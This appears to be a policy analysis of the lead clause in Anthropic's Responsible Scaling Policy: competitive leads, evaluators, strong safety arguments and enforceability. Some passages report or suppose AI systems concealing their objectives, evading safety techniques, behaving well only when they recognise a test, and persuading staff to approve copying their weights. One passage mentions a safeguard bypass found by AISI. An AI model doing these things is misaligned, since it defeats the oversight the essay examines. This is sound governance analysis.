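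Anthropic largely accepts METR's findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against the RSP.

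Anthropic's conclusion changed within days. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in a stock-market filing on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it might soon reach the threshold but had not designated any current model as past it. In a filing on 10 November, it declared the threshold met. This doesn't contradict what it had written about Mythos 5.2 a day earlier. The declaration must rely on dramatic acceleration rather than full substitution, and acceleration shows up across a series of models, so no single model has to cause it.

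The lead clause depends on a particular model having crossed the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't explain which model crosses it when the evidence is a trend. It might be the model that does most of the research, the first one that the faster research produces, or every later model. Anthropic could therefore accept that it has met the threshold and still claim that it has no highly capable model yet.

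### Dangers that do not count

The threshold leaves out most ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Help with chemical and biological weapons doesn't count towards it, even though Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

The current RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks. The Indian Express notes that several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 raised concern about autonomous AI agents, but a model that could carry out far worse attacks would not trigger the lead clause on that basis. A model that greatly sped up weapons research would not trigger it on that basis either. Anthropic includes weapons development in its general description of automated R&D, but both of its tests concern only AI research.

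One reason to single out AI research is that it could lead to all the other dangers. Another is that a developer can often deal with misuse without stopping development, by controlling who uses a model and what the model will help with. For example, Anthropic could filter requests about pathogens and give full access only to trusted biologists.

This defence works less well against theft, because a stolen model can help a weapons programme even if Anthropic never released it. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to the second-highest of RAND's five levels. For its own models, it promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, applied to more kinds of misuse. Anthropic could therefore be the only developer with such a model, protect it less well than it thinks the industry should,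 and still have no duty to delay. A delay would make the most difference in that situation, because nobody could get the same help from a competitor's model.

### Does the trigger come too late?

Even for AI research, critics can object that a doubled rate of progress is a late warning. Benchmark scores improve only after the research that produced the new model, so by the time Anthropic measures a doubling, AI may have been speeding up its work for months. The company's filings support this concern. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened.

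A late warning also leaves less time to respond. Rodriguez points out that as AI takes over more of the research, each new model arrives sooner, so developers have less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next one. The evidence may also become less reliable. Anthropic recognises in the RSP that, at this threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be good at deceiving people. Anthropic would then have to make its strong argument for safety using evidence that its own models could have manipulated.

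The definition partly answers this objection, because Anthropic can act on an acceleration it expects, as it did in November, without waiting to measure one. METR also describes the threshold as an early warning, which fits its low estimate of the risk from the July models. An earlier trigger might therefore make Anthropic use some of its lead on a delay when there is little danger, leaving less for when the danger is greater.

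These replies are reasonable, but they depend on Anthropic's forecasts being good. Outsiders can't judge whether they are. METR lists the forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. The low risk in July is also weak evidence about the risk from models several times more capable.

An earlier, less demanding trigger could limit the damage from getting the timing wrong. Before 2026, the RSP had a threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect without that threshold. Anthropic has acknowledged in every version since that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and require less demanding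 safeguards, but version 3.4 still has none for AI research.

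## How can a developer know that it leads, and by how much?

Once Anthropic has a model past the automated R&D threshold, its duty to delay depends on how close its competitors are to having one. A developer can be ahead in three ways. It may have the best model available to customers, it may have the best model anyone has built, including unreleased models, or its rivals may need a long time to cross the same threshold.

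Different companies can hold these leads at the same time. Suppose developer A sells a model that scores 100 on a test and developer B sells one that scores 98, so A leads in released models. B also has an unreleased model that scores 110, while A's best internal model scores 105. If the threshold is 120, B looks closer to it. A may still cross it first if A starts a large training run next month and B won't have the computing power for one until next year.

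The lead clause applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" develop a highly capable model, so it depends on the expected time until a rival crosses the threshold. This kind of lead is the hardest to observe. Anyone can test a released model, and a company's staff can test its internal models, but a developer can only forecast when a rival will make its next big advance, which depends on the rival's plans, equipment and luck.

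Anthropic also needs this forecast to hold for all its competitors at once. If it were 90 percent sure that each of four rivals would not cross the threshold soon, and their chances were independent, it would be only 66 percent sure that none of them would (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). To be 95 percent sure about all four, it would need to be almost 99 percent sure about each. In practice, the drop in confidence is probably smaller, because developers use similar methods and tend to advance or stall together.

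It is hard even to tell whether a rival has already crossed the threshold. METR couldn't determine whether Anthropic had crossed it, even after weeks of access to the company's internal data, and Anthropic has no such access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The test for dramatic acceleration also compares a developer's progress with its own past, so Anthropic would need a rival's records as well as the rival's newest model.

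### Who has the best released model?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the longest public record of who leads in released models. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader then changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was just over three months.

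These figures are for individual models, and a new leading model often comes from the same company as the one it replaces. In Epoch AI's scores, with data from 1 September 2026, only nine of the 17 changes in first place moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. Companies held first place for a median of about 11 weeks at a time, and OpenAI held it three times for roughly six months or longer.

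A company can stay in first place for months without being far ahead. OpenAI had the top model from April to November 2025, but in early June Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 1.2 points behind. The best score was rising by more than a point a month, so Google was about a month behind.

### Converting points into weeks

Dividing a gap in scores by the rate at which the best score rises converts the gap into time. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier analysis by the group put it at about 15 since April 2024. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index and Anthropic's newest model scored 165. At either rate, that two-point gap meant Anthropic was about seven weeks behind OpenAI in released models.

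This figure is only a rough guide because the scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's September data, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That margin of about three points either way amounts to about 11 weeks, which is more than the gap between the two companies. Some of the error may cancel out when two models take the same tests. But Epoch AI recalculates all scores together when it adds models and results, so a two-point gap can shift even if neither model has changed.

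Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months. But at 14 or 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months.

Such a difference can arise because scores don't rise at a steady rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, scored 151 when it came out in April 2026, 7.5 points below the best model at the time. At the average rate of 14 points a year, that is a gap of more than six months. But the best score had first passed 151 only five months earlier, because it barely moved between August and November 2025 and then rose quickly.

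The conversion is even weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that a rival will improve at the average speed of the frontier. If the threshold were 7 points above a rival's best model, the rival would need six months to reach it at 14 points a year, but only three if AI had doubled its pace of research. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a new leading model in early September ran from 162 to almost 171, or about seven months of progress. The threshold is also not a score on the index, and a model could do well on many benchmarks without being able to automate AI research.

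By November, the public gap had almost closed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place with 65 points on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Astra matched Fable on Epoch AI's index and was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon one point behind Astra.

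OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index a week after Anthropic declared the automated R&D threshold met. Released models did not give Anthropic clear evidence that it was ahead. It could still have had such evidence if its internal models were much better than its released ones and it somehow knew that this was not true of its rivals.

### How the choice of tests changes the leader

A lead can disappear when the tests change. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Claude Fable 5.1 led it 66 to 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to the Turkish broadcaster's report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* (TRT Haber), Artificial Analysis revised the index four days later. It added new tests and dropped a science test on which models had reached the ceiling, which narrowed the gap to 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests, and the two models, which had not changed,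 were tied at 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The later version may well be the better measure. Artificial Analysis raised the share of secret test questions from 20 to 45 percent over these revisions, which makes it harder for a model to do well by memorising the answers. But someone relying on the first version would have thought Anthropic had a clear lead, then seen no lead a week later.

The leader also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists Fable 5.2 first on a coding benchmark, with 69.9 percent against 65.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on a test of business workflows. On a benchmark of scientific work, Claude Mythos 5.2 led with 74.6 percent against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points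 on the same science benchmark. That would put it at about 77 percent, ahead of Mythos 5.2, if both companies ran the test the same way.

Companies often don't know whether they lead or by how much. OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks but Anthropic's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which Fable used a fallback model. The two models also ran at different effort settings. If the nine excluded tasks were unusually easy or hard, the true gap could differ noticeably.

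Tests of coding and research are more relevant to the lead clause than tests of office work, because the threshold concerns AI research. But developers can tune their models to these tests too. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting's effect by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

### Could anyone have known in April 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case for judging how much a developer can know about its lead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models from several companies can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.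 At that point, Anthropic seemed to be the only company with such a model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that, according to AISI, GPT-5.5 could complete the same attack and was the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. Transformer judged it similar to Mythos Preview, or slightly worse, at carrying out a full attack. AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 had matched the success rate of 3 in 10.

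Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence in early April that no rival was close. No released model had finished the range, so public information would have suggested that Anthropic was alone. But OpenAI had almost certainly trained most or all of GPT-5.5 by then, because companies usually need more than a few weeks to train and test a frontier model. OpenAI's staff knew about the model, and AISI may have known too if it had received an early version, but Anthropic had no reliable way to find out.

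OpenAI's equal success rate doesn't prove that the two models were equally good. With only 10 attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The clause also concerns AI research, which is a different skill from breaking into networks, and Anthropic may have had a longer lead in it. Still, public evidence of a lead in automated research would also leave out whatever OpenAI was about to release.

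Outsiders could have made the opposite mistake about Anthropic and concluded from Epoch AI's index that it was behind. Its best public model that April, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156, below the 158.6 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. But Epoch AI's table doesn't include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was then the only model known to have finished the range.

### Gaps between companies and countries

Published estimates consistently put the leading US companies close together and China further behind. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that comparisons by release date understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to the lead to account for this.

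| Gap | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading US companies | Often only a few months | Amodei's view in November 2026, in Mathur |
| OpenAI over Anthropic | About seven weeks | Scores on Epoch AI's index in September 2026 |
| US over Chinese models | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 | Epoch AI's index since 2023, by release date |
| US over Chinese models | About nine months | Epoch AI's average plus two months for unreleased models, in ChinaTalk |
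| US over Chinese models | Generally six to 12 months | Amodei's view in November 2026, in Mathur |
| Leading models over DeepSeek's V4 | Three to six months | DeepSeek's own estimate in April 2026, in Transformer |
| Closed over open-weight models | Four months on average | Epoch AI's index since January 2026 |

The estimates for China overlap but measure different things. DeepSeek compared one of its own models with the leading ones, and it has an interest in describing the gap as small. Amodei, who has argued for years that the United States should stay ahead, gives a range without stating a method. Epoch AI's average is the easiest to check, though it covers only public models.

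The gap between open and closed models may have widened since Epoch AI measured it. In mid-November, Zvi wrote that Artificial Analysis showed a very large gap and that no open model had yet reached the class of Claude Fable. If he meant the first Fable model, which came out on 9 June, open models were more than five months behind when he wrote.

Anthropic's closest rival matters most, because the duty to delay does not start if even one competitor is about to cross the threshold. The gap to Chinese developers would become important if OpenAI and Google were clearly behind. Anthropic might then be able to rule out Chinese developers crossing the threshold "soon" if that meant within three months, but it could rarely do so using Epoch AI's figures if it meant within a year.

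The expected wait also depends on how much rivals can copy. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. According to an estimate by the think tank IFP, reported in ChinaTalk, the top US developers have access to about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk puts the full effect of following the leader slightly higher, because followers can also buy older training data cheaply and adopt methods that others have proven.

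If this is right, a rival might need much longer to match a model that Anthropic never released than a released one. A forecast based on past gaps between released models would then underestimate that time. However, there is little evidence for the size of this effect, because IFP calibrated its estimate on a few cases, such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments. A follower could still learn from stolen secrets or from researchers who change employers.

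### What developers can't or won't share

The most important facts about a rival are usually about models it has not released. Zvi reported in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October with the top score on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, before the public could use the model. Google had announced its previous leading model, Argon, only two weeks earlier. Competitors learned of Carbon before its release only because Google chose to publicise a strong result. A company has less reason to announce a training run that is still under way, and such a run often determines whether the company will soon cross a threshold.

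Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis of any internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from automated R&D or misalignment than any model it has publicly analysed. If every developer did this, Anthropic would usually learn of a rival's highly capable model within about a month of the rival recognising how capable it was, but would still get no warning about models in training.

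Trade secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and details of its training methods from its public Risk Reports. Outside reviewers can see almost everything, but they may not disclose proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. These details would help a competitor estimate how good the next model will be. Other developers have the same commercial reasons for secrecy.

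Anthropic also doesn't always have to publish what it knows about its rivals. In the RSP, it promises a "competitive landscape analysis" comparing its current and future models with those of relevant competitors, but only if it finds that the industry's models pose a high absolute risk and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. No similar duty applies when Anthropic decides that it lacks clear evidence of a lead, so it could conclude that the lead clause doesn't apply without showing the public how it compared itself with its rivals.

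Competition law makes it risky for developers to exchange information directly. In the United States and the European Union, competitors can break the law by sharing commercially sensitive plans, because such information can help them fix prices or limit supply. A schedule of future training runs and releases could easily count as sensitive, and an agreement to delay products might look like an agreement to restrict output. Companies that shared plans for safety reasons couldn't be sure that a court would accept that justification. Amodei calls some forms of coordination on the pace of AI "legally challenging" and says they will need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

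OpenAI has suggested one measure that would reveal less. It published the perplexity of its base models (models straight after pretraining) over time and asked other developers to do the same, as Zvi reported in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word (or piece of a word) a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Developers could report perplexity months before a release without revealing how they trained the model.

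Developers could compare perplexity only if they all used the same text, kept it out of their training data and corrected for differences in how their models split text. Perplexity also does not capture the effects of later training, in which models learn much of what they need for long coding and research tasks. Two developers with equal base models could therefore be months apart in automated research. A good score could show that a rival had made a large advance in pretraining, but a poor one would not be clear evidence that the rival was far from the threshold.

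### What evaluators or a government body could add

Evaluators who work inside several companies could see most of what the companies can't show one another. Amodei has proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows at least some form of them. The evaluators' main task is to check whether a company follows its safety practices and to report incidents. Comparing companies' capabilities would be an additional task, and each company would have to agree to it.

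The evaluators wouldn't have to reveal much. At each company, they could answer two yes-or-no questions: does it have a model past an agreed threshold, and does it expect one within six months? A trusted organisation could collect the answers and tell Anthropic only whether all of them were no. This would give Anthropic much better evidence than any public benchmark does, without revealing which rival was close or how it trains its models. Even this limited answer could affect how hard companies race, and lawyers would need to check the arrangement against competition law.

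This would work only if all the companies used the same threshold, and Anthropic has changed its definition twice. The answers could also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's view of the threshold did in November. If a company can be this unsure about its own models, an evaluator's forecast for the next six months will sometimes be wrong. Frequent updates and asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would help.

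Some organisations already work with more than one of the leading companies. METR and AISI tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, and METR has also tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. AISI gave Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 the same task, so its results provide the kind of comparison that the lead clause needs. The comparison would have been even more useful if AISI had tested the companies' internal models on a regular schedule, and on AI research as well as hacking.

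But AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. It found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer, AISI was then unable to test properly whether the final version was secure. The second commitment in Appendix A requires Anthropic to match its competitors if they all have strong safety measures. If a government institute can't confirm that a rival's safeguards work, Anthropic is unlikely to have strong evidence that they do.

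A government body with legal powers could test the unreleased models of every US developer under the same conditions. It could then tell Anthropic how it compared with the others without the companies exchanging plans. The legislation that Amodei proposes would provide such powers. It would require government agencies or licensed testers to examine frontier models, and it would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

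A regulator would have no such access in China, where it would have to rely on released models, estimates of computing power and intelligence reports. That is a smaller problem as long as the closest competitors are American. A regulator able to compare these developers could also require them all to delay at the same threshold, and Anthropic's duty to delay would then no longer depend on proving that it was ahead.

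## What must be shown before work resumes, and who can enforce the clause?

If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The RSP's recommendations for the whole industry describe what such an argument should cover. The lead clause requires only an argument "along the lines of" those recommendations, so Anthropic has some room to depart from them.

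### What the argument must establish

The argument has to cover outsiders, insiders and the models themselves. For outsiders, Anthropic must show that no group of users, even with the backing of a top-tier state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the weights. It expects this to require safeguards strong enough that even well-funded attackers couldn't reliably jailbreak its models (trick them into ignoring their restrictions). It also expects to need roughly RAND security level 4, the second-highest of five, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against weight theft by state-level attackers.

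The standard and the security level don't quite match, because the argument must hold even against top-tier states, but RAND designed level 5 for the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could try to close the gap another way, for instance by arguing that a thief would need enormous computing power to do much harm with the model. That argument is stronger if the thief is a criminal gang than if it is a large state, which could supply the computing power.

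The required security would be lower if other countries and companies accepted a credible safety regime, because developers would not have to defend their weights against other members. For example, if the United States and China both joined such a regime, Anthropic could worry much less about Chinese spies. Until then, it has to plan for the strongest plausible attackers.

Anthropic must also show that malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including engineers and even the chief executive, couldn't get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Staff use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and an engineer might secretly retrain a copy of a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. This requirement is much stricter than Anthropic's current ASL-3 security standard, which doesn't cover sophisticated insiders.

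Anthropic must argue either that it hasn't trained its models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason. It could therefore rely on evidence about a model's goals, or on controls that would stop a model with dangerous ones. It expects to need some combination of monitoring, code review, limits on what each model can access, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people.

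This may be the hardest part of the argument, because Anthropic's models increasingly do its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could pass flaws on to their successors, where Anthropic would find them hard to detect or fix. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Anthropic would need evidence a deceptive model couldn't easily fake, such as activity logs outside the model's control.

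All this could outlast a lead of a few months, since Karnofsky thought security alone might require a pause of years. So if Anthropic stopped training, it would probably resume because it had lost its lead, before it had a strong argument.

### Fixed lists of safeguards or a strong argument?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still relied on ASL Standards, but Anthropic now considers specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. Its experience with similarly specific testing rules supports this view. A requirement to test models every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and Anthropic found that new research could make prescribed test methods outdated.

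A developer can also complete every item on a list and still be unsafe. Suppose a list requires two employees to approve any copying of the weights. Whoever wrote the list may not have foreseen a model that could persuade both employees to approve a copy. If the developer instead has to argue that nobody can steal the weights, it must address this possibility as soon as someone thinks of it.

The advantage of a list is that other people can check it. An auditor could check the access records to see whether two people approved every copy. But competent experts could disagree about whether an argument is strong, especially if the company's revenue depends on the answer. Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that developers may have very different views about what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but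 under the lead clause Anthropic decides for itself.

Anthropic moved away from lists gradually. In October 2024 it replaced many of the detailed ASL-3 requirements with more general standards. As Williams and Freund point out, it had also promised that once AI could automate entry-level research at Anthropic, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. That commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, and now has to make an argument only at a higher threshold and under certain competitive conditions.

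A list of required measures suits familiar problems such as theft, where security experts know many measures that every developer should take. An argument makes more sense for dangerous goals, because nobody knows which measures would be enough. Anthropic could have required a minimum list for security and an argument for everything else. Its promise to keep its ASL-3 protections sets a similar minimum for current models, but the lead clause has none.

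### Who decides whether the argument is good enough?

The RSP has no separate procedure for the lead clause, so the decision would presumably follow the procedure for Risk Reports. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

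The board of directors and the LTBT normally receive the report, the internal comments and the decision only after these two people have made it. Both bodies must approve the report if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Anthropic doesn't specify who determines whether the analysis plays a major role.

This extra approval is least likely to apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead, because the only developer at the threshold can't point to a comparable model. If Anthropic then claimed to have a strong argument, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could accept it on their own.

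Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but the RSP doesn't require a new one before a delay ends, so the company could resume work between reports. It would later have to explain any decision to start using a significantly riskier model internally, and discuss whether that decision still looked reasonable.

External review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the report so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions were right. On a natural reading, a report meets this description if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the LTBT believes it does. Since April, the LTBT has also been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report, although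 METR reviewed part of that report anyway.

The LTBT must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days, so the comments can appear after Anthropic has gone ahead. Anthropic wants reviews completed before the board and the LTBT consider the report, but hasn't yet promised this. Even a very critical review wouldn't stop Anthropic from resuming.

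About once a year, another outside party checks only whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in the RSP. For example, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time and sent it to the LTBT, but wouldn't assess the quality of the strong argument in it.

### METR's review of the February report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) shows what an external reviewer can find. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research because it couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

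METR found several problems with the survey. One was that the most reassuring answer available for the key question was that Opus 4.6 had less than a 50 percent chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40 percent or 1 percent. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting employees enter any percentage.

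METR thought the survey's wording could also make employees more likely to give reassuring answers. Employees read in the survey that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the stricter ASL-4 safeguards applied, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR warned that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and left the criticism out of its updated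 assessment.

METR also objected that Anthropic had mainly tried to rule out full automation, even though AI could speed up progress enormously before that point. For example, models might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR added that Anthropic should have explained why automating AI research would become dangerous before automating other fields, such as biology.

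METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it judged the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate, and wrote that with only that evidence it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It relied heavily on its own tests and on months of use without any credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

Anthropic would struggle to make a strong argument with evidence like this. The lead clause requires it to show that it is right about the risk. METR's criticisms suggest that the February report wouldn't have met that standard for automated research, though Anthropic didn't have to meet it then. Anthropic also couldn't draw on months of public use as evidence about a model it is withholding.

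METR had substantial access. For an earlier review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on the same model, METR (2026) received the unredacted report. It started its review of automated research on 6 March with non-public documents and published its findings on 8 May. A two-month review would take up much of a lead that might last only a few months.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review. It didn't use that right or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. In the RSP, Anthropic promises that external reviewers may publish what they like, apart from confidential information.

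### Can anyone force Anthropic to comply?

Anthropic calls the RSP a voluntary framework, and the company can change it quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but there is no waiting period. The board could therefore remove the lead clause on the same day the clause would have required a delay. Anthropic routinely changes the policy, and published five versions between February and July 2026.

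Under the RSP, the LTBT can't veto a change, but it can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share offering. It could replace directors who weakened the lead clause, or threaten to do so in advance. However, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT, and sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. The founders will also control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters.

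California's SB 53 most likely doesn't require Anthropic to follow the lead clause, unless the company has also included the clause in its compliance framework. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But Anthropic writes in a footnote to the RSP that it addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. Williams and Freund identify the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to meet its obligations under the law.

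This is somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic also writes that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements". SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, so the attorney general might have a case if Anthropic knowingly made a false claim that it was following the lead clause. That case would be about the false claim, and the company could avoid it by openly changing its policy. A $1 million penalty would also be tiny for Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the $16.8 billion in revenue that thezvi reports.

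SB 53 also requires developers to send California quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's Risk Reports seem broadly consistent with what those reports must contain. State officials might therefore learn that a model was dangerous, but SB 53, unlike the laws Amodei has proposed, doesn't let them order a delay.

Anthropic's legal form gives its directors more freedom to delay development but doesn't oblige them to. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. If stockholders sued over revenue lost in a delay, the directors could reply that they had to consider everyone's safety. But the directors could consider the same interests and decide to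 continue, for instance because they thought a careless rival would otherwise take the lead.

Members of the public can't sue to enforce this balance. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. Anthropic could be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it lists, according to estimates in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, so an investor with about a millionth of the company could sue. Winning would be much harder, because Delaware courts usually defer to directors who have informed themselves and have no personal interest in the decision.

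### What the prospectus tells investors

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee it will get them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that it might discover a dangerous ability only after a release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted by The New Republic.

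According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The prospectus presents this as a business risk. The strong-argument requirement is meant to solve the same problem, and the lead clause could require a delay if it occurred.

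thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the pace of frontier AI on its own. On this reading, the company's main business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That would give it a strong commercial reason to avoid the lead clause, because the clause could require a delay just as AI began to speed up its research.

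But a few weeks later, Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Companies list risks in a prospectus largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are a poor guide to what Anthropic will do. The warnings may even make a delay easier, because investors who knew about the safety risks would struggle to claim that the company had misled them.

Anthropic could probably afford a short delay. The New Republic puts its commitments to buy computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel, while thezvi estimates roughly $800 billion in total. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If it spread the payments evenly over ten years, that money would cover about one and a half to almost three years of payments, even with no revenue. It would also keep selling its existing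 models during a delay. Investors would probably worry more about Anthropic falling behind its rivals than about the cost of waiting.

### Does outside scrutiny make evasion costly?

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. This is a particular problem for the part of the argument about insiders, since the chief executive would help decide whether the company had adequate controls on the chief executive.

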